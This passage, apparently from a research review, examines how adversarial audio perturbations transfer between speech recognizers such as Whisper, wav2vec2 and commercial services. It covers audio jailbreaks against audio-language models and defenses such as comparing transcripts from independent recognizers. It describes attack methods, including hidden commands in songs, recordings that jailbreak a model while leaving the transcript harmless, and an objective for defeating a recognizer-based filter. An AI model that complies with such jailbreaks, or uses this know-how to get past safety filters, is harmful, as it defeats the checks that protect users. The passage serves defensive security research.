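The closest available measurements to transfer between Whisper sizes come from two sizes of wav2vec2. Untargeted perturbations transferred between them and raised error rates to 37% and 46%, but the attack on the smaller pretrained encoder had little effect on the large model. The Whisper sizes also have separate weights, so perturbations transferred between them may partly garble the transcripts, but this is only a reasonable guess.

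Whisper's multilingual models have different weights, but all of them guess the language before transcribing unless the user specifies it. Olivier and Raj built perturbations that changed this guess in Whisper medium, and the transcripts often became a nonsensical mix of two languages. A single perturbation could do this to many recordings, though they tested it only on the model they had made it for. A jailbreak perturbation that happened to change the language guess could spoil a whole transcript. A service can avoid this failure by setting the language in advance.

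### Why transcription errors may be a poor guide to jailbreaks

The strong untargeted results all come from perturbations that attack a recognizer or its encoder. Most of these are optimized directly to cause wrong words on the source model, then evaluated by counting wrong words on the target. A jailbreak perturbation is instead optimized to produce a harmful answer, so the optimization favors damaging the words only if that helps produce the answer.

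When the perturbation is added to a spoken harmful request, distorting the words may hinder the attack, because the audio-language model has to understand the request before it can carry it out. The optimization may therefore favor perturbations that leave the words clear enough for a separate recognizer to transcribe. This may be why most of the transcripts that Chen, Song and colleagues scored still looked harmful, even though their attack had almost no limit on the size of the perturbation.

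Whisper correctly transcribed the stealthy recordings that Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins made to attack SALMONN, even though SALMONN's speech encoder comes from Whisper. If the error rates for fine-tuned copies of Whisper applied equally to jailbreaks, Whisper should have gotten most of these recordings wrong. The tight limits on the stealthy perturbations may explain part of the difference, but what the perturbations were optimized to do probably matters too.

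A fine-tuned copy of Whisper starts with Whisper's encoder and decoder, while an audio-language model has a language model in place of that decoder. The recurrent recognizers show that a perturbation can ruin a transcript even when only the encoder is the same. But both of those systems were transcribers, and no comparable experiment has paired a transcriber with a model that answers questions.

Results on targeted transfer apply best to attacks that target a spoken command, such as the encoder-matching attack of Ziv and colleagues, because the attacker wants particular words to be recognized, as in the recognizer experiments. If Qwen2-Audio's encoder is a further-trained version of Whisper's, the wav2vec2 results suggest that a standalone Whisper might transcribe some, but not all, of the command's words.

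## Perturbations designed to transfer

Most of the attackers described so far optimized a perturbation for one model, and any effect on another was incidental. Some researchers design perturbations to transfer, because a real attacker seldom has the weights of the target system. These perturbations garble the transcripts of recognizers, including Whisper, that share no weights with the source model. Making a recognizer transcribe a chosen sentence is harder, though one team managed it with short spoken commands.

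### Within the Whisper family and outside it

Earlier attacks on Whisper left open whether a perturbation made on one size of the model affects another. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on the two smallest sizes, tiny and base. They also included three sizes of Speech2Text, a separate family of recognizers. They used each of the five models both to make perturbations and to test them. The perturbations were untargeted and about 30 decibels weaker than the speech.

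The researchers compared an ordinary gradient attack with three methods meant to transfer better. Two of these stabilize the search so that it depends less on local features of the source model. The third changes only the parts of a recording where someone is speaking. The table gives word error rates on 500 audiobook recordings.

| Source → target | Clean speech | Ordinary attack | Best of the three methods |
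|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny → Whisper base | 4.5% | 43.8% | 56.0% |
| Whisper base → Whisper tiny | 6.0% | 53.5% | 53.8% |
| Whisper → Speech2Text | 3.1–3.7% | 13.6–21.0% | 18.7–28.3% |
| Speech2Text → Whisper | 4.5–6.0% | 8.8–18.1% | 19.5–36.1% |
| One Speech2Text size → another | 3.1–3.7% | 17.1–49.7% | 37.5–65.9% |

White noise of the same strength left every model close to its clean error rate, so the optimization caused these errors. Even the ordinary attack transferred easily between the two Whisper models, which share no weights, probably because their design and training data are similar. Developers who pair a Whisper transcriber with an audio-language model that contains a Whisper encoder of a different size should therefore not assume that an attack on one will fail on the other.

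The methods designed to transfer made more difference between model families than within them. They roughly doubled the error rates that Speech2Text perturbations caused on Whisper, but the transcripts still kept most of their words. The paper's tables show some identical figures for two different test sets, including all the white-noise results at 30 decibels, so a few may be copying errors. The gap between related and unrelated models is too wide for such errors to explain.

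### Aiming at what recognizers have in common

The methods in this group rest on one idea, which a simplified model makes clearer. Split the gradient of each recognizer $i$, taken with respect to the sound, into a part $s$ that all recognizers share and a part $q_i$ peculiar to that model:

$$g_i = s + q_i$$

Suppose that the peculiar parts are equally large and unrelated to $s$ and to one another. If an attacker follows the average gradient of $K$ source models, a small perturbation of fixed size harms an unseen recognizer in proportion to

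$$\frac{\|s\|^2}{\sqrt{\|s\|^2 + \|q\|^2/K}}$$

With invented values of 1 for $\|s\|$ and 2 for $\|q\|$, the harm to the separate recognizer is 0.45 with one source model and 0.71 with four. A perturbation that follows only the shared part increases this harm to 1, but reduces the harm to the source model from 2.2 to 1. An attacker who wants a perturbation to transfer can therefore use several source models, or build the attack around features of sound that many recognizers presumably need.

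In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) added a second objective to three existing attacks that try to make a recognizer output a chosen sentence. This objective pulls the basic acoustic features of the perturbed recording toward those of someone saying that sentence. The features came from WavLM, a speech model trained by self-supervision. They made the perturbations against DeepSpeech2, an older recognizer unrelated to Whisper.

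The researchers then gave 200 perturbed recordings to Whisper-large-v3 and to commercial recognizers from Alibaba and iFlytek. They counted an attack as successful when more than half the characters in the transcript were wrong. The added objective raised the success rate on Whisper from 10.5–38.5%, depending on the attack, to 42–60%. The commercial recognizers also made many more errors. These results all measure garbling, because the researchers did not score whether the sentence each attack aimed for on DeepSpeech2 appeared in the other recognizers' transcripts. They leave better targeted transfer to future work.

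These perturbations were loud, at 7.6 to 15 decibels below the speech. A perturbation 8.8 decibels below the speech has more than a third of its amplitude. Loudness alone probably doesn't explain the errors. Two of the improved attacks raised Whisper's word error rate to about 77%, more than twice the rate that much louder white noise caused in the largest Whisper model in Olivier and Raj's tests.

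The benefit of targeting a WavLM layer shrank with depth, although Jin and colleagues had expected the deeper layers, which capture more of the meaning, to be the better target. They suggest that deeper features depend more on how a particular model was trained, whereas recognizers all represent simple patterns of pitch and timing in much the same way.

### The same recordings on Whisper and an audio-language model

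AudioShield, a privacy tool built on similar reasoning, alters a caller's voice so that the person at the other end can follow the conversation but an eavesdropper's speech recognizer can't. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool compresses speech into a code, adds a change computed in advance, and turns the code back into sound. The same change works on any speech. The team computed it on DeepSpeech2 and steered it toward the features of a spoken phrase, such as "open the door".

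They tested the tool on 2,000 recordings and counted a success when at least half the characters were wrong.

| Target | Relation to Whisper | Success rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Unknown | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| Amazon | Unknown | 77.8% | 82.5% |
| iFlytek | Unknown | 80.1% | 88.8% |
| Alibaba | Unknown | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Audio | Encoder started from Whisper large-v2 | 77.2% | 99.5% |
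| MooER, a recognizer built on a language model | Unclear | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Standalone Whisper | 85.4% | 96.8% |

Success doesn't follow lineage here. DeepSpeech2 is unrelated to Whisper, yet Whisper's transcripts were ruined about as often as those of the commercial services.

The same perturbation garbled the transcripts of both Qwen-Audio, an audio-language model, and Whisper, a standalone recognizer. This is unusually close to the situation of a service that runs both kinds of system. But the perturbation was computed on neither model, and the researchers used Qwen-Audio only to transcribe. The experiment therefore shows that one perturbation can affect both systems, but not that an attack computed on Qwen-Audio would affect Whisper.

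Some of the errors may also come from poor audio quality. Listeners rated the altered speech 2.9 out of 5, and an automatic quality measure gave it 2.45, compared with 3.99 for clean recordings. The table also excludes empty transcripts and those that repeated a short string many times, two kinds of failure that a real filter would encounter.

The phrase used to steer the perturbation did not transfer. In examples from iFlytek, "one season, they might do well" became "most of the time", and none of the printed transcripts contains the steering phrase, "open the door". Jin and colleagues say that nobody could use AudioShield to plant specific malicious instructions in a transcript.

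### Speech that people still understand

A newer attack garbles transcripts with much less damage to the sound. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use WavLM, but they alter a recording's WavLM features instead of adding noise to the recording. They then rebuild the audio with a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound. They optimized the changes on Whisper-small alone, aiming only to cause errors.

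Whisper-small's word error rate rose to 75.4%. On recognizers not used in the optimization, the rates were 53.0% for Whisper-large, 42.1% for a wav2vec2 recognizer and 39.8% for one based on HuBERT. People who transcribed the same kind of audio made errors in 5.5% of words. When the researchers rebuilt the audio without the attack objective, the error rate was 6.6%, so rebuilding alone caused few errors.

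Liao and colleagues report that their attack raises word error rate on unseen recognizers by an average of 26.6 percentage points more than the strongest earlier method. That average combines Whisper models with unrelated ones, so it doesn't show how well the attack transfers outside the Whisper family. The separate figures suggest that relatives of the source model are affected most, but that recognizers unrelated to Whisper also get a large share of words wrong. HuBERT and wav2vec2 were trained by self-supervision, as WavLM was, so perturbations that change WavLM's features may transfer to them particularly well. A recognizer trained in some other way might be less affected.

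On its own source model, the attack was slightly weaker than two ordinary attacks, which reached 77.7% and 78.8%. The simplified model predicts this tradeoff, since a perturbation that relies less on features specific to one model should be somewhat less effective against that model.

Rebuilt speech also got past defenses aimed at added noise. After the researchers trained Whisper-small on perturbed recordings, its error rate under an ordinary attack dropped from 61.1% to 8.7%. The same training helped very little against rebuilt speech, where the error rate was still 71.3%. Developers who fine-tune Whisper to resist ordinary perturbations, as Nafez and colleagues did, may need to test it on rebuilt speech as well.

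Researchers disagree about which shared features matter. Liao and colleagues credit higher-level acoustic and phonetic information in WavLM, while the team that added WavLM features to existing attacks found that the lowest layers worked best. The attacks differ in other ways, so both could be right about their own method. The evidence that shared features help perturbations transfer is stronger than the evidence for which features are responsible.

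### When the chosen words arrive

A perturbed recording can garble a recognizer's transcript without producing the attacker's chosen text. *Watch What You Pretrain For* reports both outcomes for 85 recordings optimized on two self-supervised recognizers. The transcripts matched 50% to 81% of the attacker's words on six other recognizers whose self-supervised training used similar data, about 20% on two with different pretraining data, and only 6% to 8% on four without self-supervised pretraining. Those last four still had word error rates of 63% to 91%.

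According to the paper, making a recognizer output a chosen sentence requires much more overlap between the two models' features than causing an error does. The comparison does not include Whisper. Like the last four recognizers, Whisper had no self-supervised pretraining, so one might expect it to transcribe the wrong words too, but not the attacker's sentence.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, show that targeted perturbations can transfer to Whisper from recognizers that share no weights with it. They used four source recognizers, all from outside the Whisper family, to hide ten short commands, such as "open the door" and "send a text", in songs. Whisper models from base to large-v3 transcribed every command exactly, as did online services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. For large-v3, the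 perturbations averaged 23.5 decibels below the music.

The perfect score means that at least one recording of each command worked. It doesn't measure the chance that any single recording works. The test on Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa is more informative. The researchers made ten recordings per command and played each up to three times, and on average 6.6 of the ten worked.

The perturbation also begins as a quiet copy of a synthetic voice speaking the command, which distinguishes the method from one that exploits a model's quirks. Traces of that speech remain. After listening twice on headphones, participants recognized 22.6% of the commands, though only 3.7% through laptop speakers. Fang and colleagues also noticed that more accurate recognizers seemed easier to attack, and suggest that these recognizers detect faint features better. Even with a single source recognizer, the attack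 succeeded on an average of 81% of commands. These results suggest that Whisper was partly responding to faint speech, which would be a feature that carries over between recognizers.

### From a wrong transcript to a jailbreak

A garbled transcript can disrupt a service, but it does not add a harmful request to the text. Garbling helps a jailbreak get past a filter only when the carrier audio itself contains a harmful request.

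Transfer is a problem for an attacker who wants to garble a filter's transcript, because the request must stay intelligible to the audio-language model. Qwen-Audio got almost no words right on audio perturbed by AudioShield. A perturbation that disrupts the features all recognizers depend on would probably destroy the request for the model as well as for the filter. The attacker would need one that garbles the recognizer's transcript without making the request unintelligible to the model, and none of the garbling studies looked for such a difference.

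Planting chosen words also has limits. If someone hid a harmful request in a song using Fang and colleagues' method, the song would conceal it from people nearby, but the request would still appear in the transcript, where a language model could refuse it or a filter could block it. The commands in those tests were at most seven words long, and the chance of an exact transcript falls quickly as commands get longer.

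A more worrying attack would use a recording that jailbreaks an audio-language model while making an unrelated recognizer transcribe a harmless sentence chosen by the attacker. None of these six studies or the jailbreak experiments described earlier tested this, and how hard it would be is unknown.

However, an attacker may not need the combination. In Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins's stealthy recordings, the carrier audio already contained a harmless sentence for Whisper to transcribe.

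## What a recognizer of independent design adds

An operator concerned about shared encoders can choose a recognizer unrelated to Whisper. The operator can use that recognizer alone for transcription, or run it alongside Whisper and treat disagreement between the transcripts as a warning. Both uses depend on how unrelated the two recognizers are.

### What independence consists of

Two recognizers can share trained weights, an architecture, a front end (the step that prepares the waveform for the network) or training data. Different weights alone offer little protection against transfer, since perturbations transferred easily between Whisper tiny and Whisper base.

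wav2vec2 differs from Whisper in more respects. A comparison of recognizers in *E2E-VGuard* (2025), a paper on speech synthesis, lists Whisper as a Transformer and wav2vec2 as a Transformer with convolutional layers. Those layers take in the waveform directly, so wav2vec2 has no spectrogram step. It also learned to transcribe by a different method, in which the network labels each short stretch of sound and the labels then collapse into text. The difference in design costs little accuracy on clean read speech, where wav2vec2 gets 3.4% of words wrong and the large Whisper model 2.7%. Even so, the rebuilt speech that Liao and colleagues optimized on Whisper-small made a wav2vec2 recognizer get about two words in five wrong.

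Training data is the hardest component to check. Developers sometimes train a new recognizer on Whisper's transcripts because hand-transcribed speech is scarce. Such a recognizer learns to reproduce Whisper's output, including some of its mistakes, even if it starts from random weights. Distil-Whisper, a faster recognizer from Hugging Face, was reportedly trained this way and kept Whisper's encoder, so pairing it with Whisper would add very little independence.

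The errors recognizers make on ordinary speech give a rough idea of how much they differ. *Sommelier* (2026) describes a system for preparing speech data that combines Whisper-large-v3 with two other recognizers, Canary and Parakeet, by voting. The word error rate fell from 6.26% to 3.92%. Voting would not help if all three made the same mistakes, so their mistakes must differ at least in part. Running all three took about three times as long as running Whisper alone, mainly because Canary is slow.

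*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) measures agreement more directly, though in a neighboring field. It compares detectors of synthetic speech built on two separately trained encoders. Their scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 on four easier kinds of fake and at 0.857 on the hardest. Much of that agreement is harmless, since two good detectors should agree when both are right. But 0.857 is still high, and it would be a mistake to assume that the two encoders' failures are unrelated.

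### Detecting attacks by comparing recognizers

The idea of comparing recognizers is older than the audio-language models discussed here. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) borrowed it from software engineering, where separate teams sometimes write the same program so that a flaw in one version shows up as a disagreement between versions.

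Their detector protects a target recognizer, an early version of DeepSpeech, by running the same recording through one or more auxiliary recognizers. It converts each transcript into a phonetic code, so words that sound alike count as nearly the same. It then scores how similar the target's transcript is to each of the others, and a small classifier uses those scores to classify the recording as an attack or not.

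In one example, a speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the perturbation makes the target transcribe it as "A sight for sore eyes". A slightly newer version of DeepSpeech transcribed the same audio as "I wish you live", while Google's and Amazon's recognizers transcribed the speaker correctly. The researchers tested the detector on 2,400 ordinary recordings and 2,400 attacks.

| Recognizers compared with the target | False alarms | Missed attacks |
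|---|---|---|
| Newer DeepSpeech | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 0.04% | 0.21% |

The newer DeepSpeech has the same architecture as the target, yet it worked about as well for detection as the unrelated commercial systems. This agrees with the later finding that perturbations almost never transferred between copies of DeepSpeech that differed only by chance. The second recognizer's accuracy mattered more than how much its design differed from the target's. With Kaldi, which made too many errors on ordinary speech, the detector was right less than 80% of the time.

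Those figures probably don't apply to a pair like Whisper and a fine-tuned copy of it, since perturbations now transfer easily between such closely related models. The detector could still register a difference if the two models produced different nonsense.

The test of untargeted attacks is weaker than it looks because Zeng and colleagues did not optimize any perturbations for it. They added noise 6 decibels louder than the speech to 118 ordinary recordings, and the detector flagged more than 90% of the noisy recordings at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. The detector would presumably also flag a real caller on a noisy street.

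### Perturbations that fool more than one recognizer

Zeng and colleagues expected someone to eventually make perturbations that fool several recognizers at once. They had none to test, so they simulated the similarity scores that such recordings would produce. If a perturbation makes the target and Google's recognizer write the same false command, their transcripts agree as closely as they would on ordinary speech. They therefore drew a high score at random from the ordinary recordings for each auxiliary recognizer that was supposedly fooled, and a low score from the real attacks for each one that wasn't.

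A detector trained only on the real attacks still caught 99.83% of these invented cases when one of the three auxiliary recognizers was fooled. When two were fooled, it caught 30% to 65%, depending on which two. Training on invented cases of the harder kind reduced the miss rate to 2.08% but raised the false alarm rate to 3.47%, nearly 90 times that of the original three-recognizer detector.

Drawing each score separately assumes that fooling two recognizers has no effect on the third, which favors the detector. A perturbation strong enough to make three recognizers transcribe "open the door" would probably push the fourth toward the same transcript. If one of the songs in which Fang, Wang and colleagues hid commands fooled every recognizer in the comparison, the transcripts would match and the detector would not flag the song.

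### When every transcript is correct

Comparing two recognizers' transcripts detects a perturbation when it changes one but not the other. The stealthy recordings that Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins made to attack SALMONN did not change Whisper's transcript. An unrelated recognizer would most likely produce the same harmless transcript, so the two would agree and the service would not detect the attack.

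To catch that kind of attack, a check has to compare the transcript with the audio-language model's own interpretation of the recording. Asking the model to transcribe the audio may not reveal much, because a perturbation can evidently change what a model does with words it still recognizes correctly. The sound that Ma, Qian and colleagues made for Qwen2-Audio overrode an instruction while leaving almost all the words intact.

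Comparing replies looks more promising. A service could send the independent recognizer's transcript to the language model as text and check whether the reply is similar to the one the audio gets. If the transcript asks about the weather and gets a forecast, but the audio gets instructions for something harmful, the perturbation is the likely cause. The table compares the two checks, with entries inferred from how they work.

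| Recording | Compare two recognizers | Compare the answer to the transcript with the answer to the audio |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden command that only Whisper and the audio-language model pick up | Transcripts differ | Answers differ |
| A jailbreak that leaves every transcript correct | No difference | Answers differ |
| A faint command that every system picks up | No difference | No difference |
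| A harmful request spoken openly | No difference | No difference |

In the last two rows, the attacker's words are in the transcript, where a content filter can read them. The answer check might also catch the forced rude reply that Llama-Guard-3 rated safe, since it looks for a mismatch with the transcript whether or not the reply is dangerous. It would raise false alarms of its own, for example when a person asks "What's that noise?", because the correct answer depends on a sound that the transcript leaves out.

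There appears to be no published test of either check on audio jailbreaks. The nearest recent relative is *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), which runs one recognizer several times with its numbers rounded to different precisions. A perturbation tuned to one precision may fail at another, whereas ordinary speech should survive the change. The detector averages the disagreement over all pairs of the $K$ transcripts:

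$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} s\big(f_{p_i}(x), f_{p_j}(x)\big)$$

Here $f_{p_i}$ is the recognizer at precision $p_i$ and $s$ is the word error rate between two transcripts. This method doesn't need a second recognizer, but it also misses perturbations that leave the transcript correct at every precision, because their score is zero. It would be worth applying the method to an audio-language model's answers instead of a recognizer's transcripts, since that might catch such perturbations.

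Independence serves a different purpose when the transcript replaces the audio, because a perturbation can then reach the language model only by changing the transcript. If the service transcribes with Whisper, an encoder-only attack like that of Ziv and colleagues may insert its command into the transcript. A recognizer with an unrelated encoder removes that route because the two systems no longer share the weights that the perturbation exploits, but perturbations designed to transfer between models remain a risk.

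### What the false alarms cost

Attacks are rare among ordinary requests, so even a good detector mostly flags harmless requests. If a service receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, it will catch 90 attacks and raise 19,998 false alarms. Only about one flag in 223 will be an attack.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million requests | Share of flags that are attacks |
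|---|---|---|
| 2% (assumed) | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| 3.47% (Zeng and colleagues, trained on invented cases) | 34,697 | 0.3% |
| 0.04% (Zeng and colleagues, original three-recognizer detector) | 400 | 18% |

The detection rate stays at 90% throughout the table. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of all flags to be real attacks.

The 0.04% figure is also fragile, because it comes from a single false alarm in 2,400 recordings of clean read speech. Real requests contain music, silence and people talking over each other. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes how Whisper invents text for recordings that contain no speech, or repeats earlier text in a loop. Another recognizer might write nothing for the same recording, so the comparison would flag a harmless clip of traffic noise.

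A service can reduce this problem by running a second check on flagged recordings before it blocks anyone. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, 81 attacks and about 400 false alarms would remain. If both checks wrongly flagged the same noisy recordings, far more false alarms would remain.

### What tests of whole systems show

The comparison of defenses by Feng and colleagues is the broadest recent test, but its input guard, VoiceShield, doesn't use a transcript. The guard averages the output of a frozen Whisper-small encoder over the whole recording and passes that average to a small classifier (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *VoiceSHIELD-Small*). Whisper's decoder can produce a transcript at the same time, but the transcript doesn't affect the decision. The results therefore don't measure transcript filtering, and the guard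 isn't independent of Whisper.

Feng and colleagues compared it with a defensive prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that the ten models answered unsafely.

| Attack | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore its rules | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
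| Burying the request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices, accents and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 edited versions of the sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield's training explains many of the results in its column. Ranjan and colleagues trained it on English studio recordings of actors trying to manipulate a voice assistant, for instance by telling it to ignore its instructions. VoiceShield stopped almost all attacks of that type but hardly any that used other voices and languages.

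It wrongly flagged one of 647 safe clips in its developers' test. But when Feng and colleagues used harmless requests about sensitive subjects, such as a story about a character who takes heroin, refusals rose by 13.6 percentage points. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of audio can therefore be badly wrong for another.

None of these failures required a transcription error. The first three attacks used clear synthetic speech. For the other two, the researchers regenerated recordings until Whisper-large-v3 could transcribe them within a set error limit. An accurate transcript would have contained the full role-play or buried request, and an independently designed recognizer would have produced much the same words. The experiment doesn't show whether a good text filter would have stopped more of these attacks than VoiceShield did.

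In *From Prompt to Perturbation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked six systems, including two cascades, in which a separate speech recognizer transcribes the audio for a text model. One cascade combined Whisper with the text model Qwen2, and the other was DuplexCascade. The attack, which used no gradients, repeatedly reworded 21 harmful requests, surrounded them with harmless questions, and added background noise, echo or changes of speed. GPT-4o judged whether the answers broke the rules, and people settled unclear cases.

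| Version of the attack | Whisper + Qwen2 | DuplexCascade | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request with noise | 37.1% | 34.8% | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| Jailbreak wording, unaltered sound | 30.7% | 53.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Repeated rewording with noise | 77.6% | 73.3% | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| Full attack | 83.4% | 79.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% |

The cascades were about as vulnerable as the audio-language models. Huang and colleagues write that cascades often needed five to seven rounds of rewording, but their table shows the attack succeeding against Whisper with Qwen2 after three to six rounds and against SALMONN, which takes in audio directly, after four to seven. The final success rates make the attack look more effective than it is, because they come from the best round for each request.

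Most of the jump from 30.7% to 77.6% on Whisper with Qwen2 probably came from rewording rather than noise. The comparison can't isolate the effect of noise, because the noisy version also had repeated rewording and the quiet one apparently did not. The noise was 10 to 15 decibels below the speech, which Whisper normally handles well, and in a cascade the sound can affect the result only through the transcript.

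*Now You Hear Me* (2026) separates the effect of words from that of sound more cleanly by giving models the same kind of story-framed jailbreak as text and as speech. GPT-4o Realtime complied with 44.4% of one set of requests in text and 57.9% in speech, and with 40.0% and 66.7% of another set. Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly more vulnerable to text. Converting speech to text might therefore remove some of the risk for some models, but much of the risk comes from the wording, which any accurate recognizer preserves.

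Tests without gradients may also make a defensive prompt seem more effective than it is. Chen and colleagues tried a similar reminder on Qwen2-Audio with their AudioJailbreak recordings, which do contain optimized perturbations. The model still gave the rude reply that the attack was designed to force, apparently because it did not classify one swear word as irresponsible.

### An attacker who knows both systems

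Everything so far assumes that the attacker ignores the recognizer. An attacker with the weights of both systems can include it in the objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y^{*}\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\big(r(x+\delta),\, t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

The first term is the ordinary jailbreak objective. In the second, $r$ is the recognizer, $t$ is the transcript the attacker wants from it, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight. How much harder the attack becomes depends on $t$. If $t$ is the carrier's own words, the perturbation only has to leave the recognizer's transcript unchanged, but if $t$ is a hidden command, it has to steer both systems toward the attacker's chosen outputs.

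As a simplification, suppose each system responds to the sound along a single direction, with equal sensitivity and an angle $\theta$ between the two directions. Attacking the audio-language model without affecting the recognizer then requires a perturbation $1/\sin\theta$ times as large as an attack that ignores the recognizer. Changing both systems' responses by the same amount requires one $1/\cos(\theta/2)$ times as large as that same attack.

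| Angle between the systems | Size needed to leave the recognizer undisturbed | Size needed to steer both |
|---|---|---|
| 30° (closely related) | 2.00 times | 1.04 times |
| 60° | 1.15 times | 1.15 times |
| 90° (unrelated) | 1.00 times | 1.41 times |

Using an independent recognizer makes it harder for an attacker to fool both the recognizer and the audio-language model, but easier to fool the model without affecting the recognizer. A jailbreak hidden in harmless speech only requires the second, so independence doesn't protect against it and may even help the attacker. Real networks are nonlinear and respond along many directions, so the table can suggest whether independence makes an attack harder or easier, but not by how much.

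There is little evidence on how much a recognizer of independent design adds. Zeng and colleagues tried to make recordings that fooled two recognizers by attacking one, then adding a perturbation against the other to the result. Every attempt failed, including one with two versions of DeepSpeech. But the second perturbation can spoil the first when the attacks are done in sequence, so these failures are only weak evidence about whether an attacker could succeed by optimizing against both at once. Fang and colleagues used four recognizers together, but they were planting spoken commands and did not have to overcome a refusal.

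Keeping the recognizer's weights secret would prevent the attacker from computing its gradients, which Zeng and colleagues count as an advantage of commercial services. Secrecy helps less than it did in 2018, since AudioShield garbled the transcripts of four commercial recognizers without access to any of them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that optimized a jailbreak against both an audio-language model and an unrelated recognizer, so nobody knows how much louder or less reliable the perturbation would have to be.
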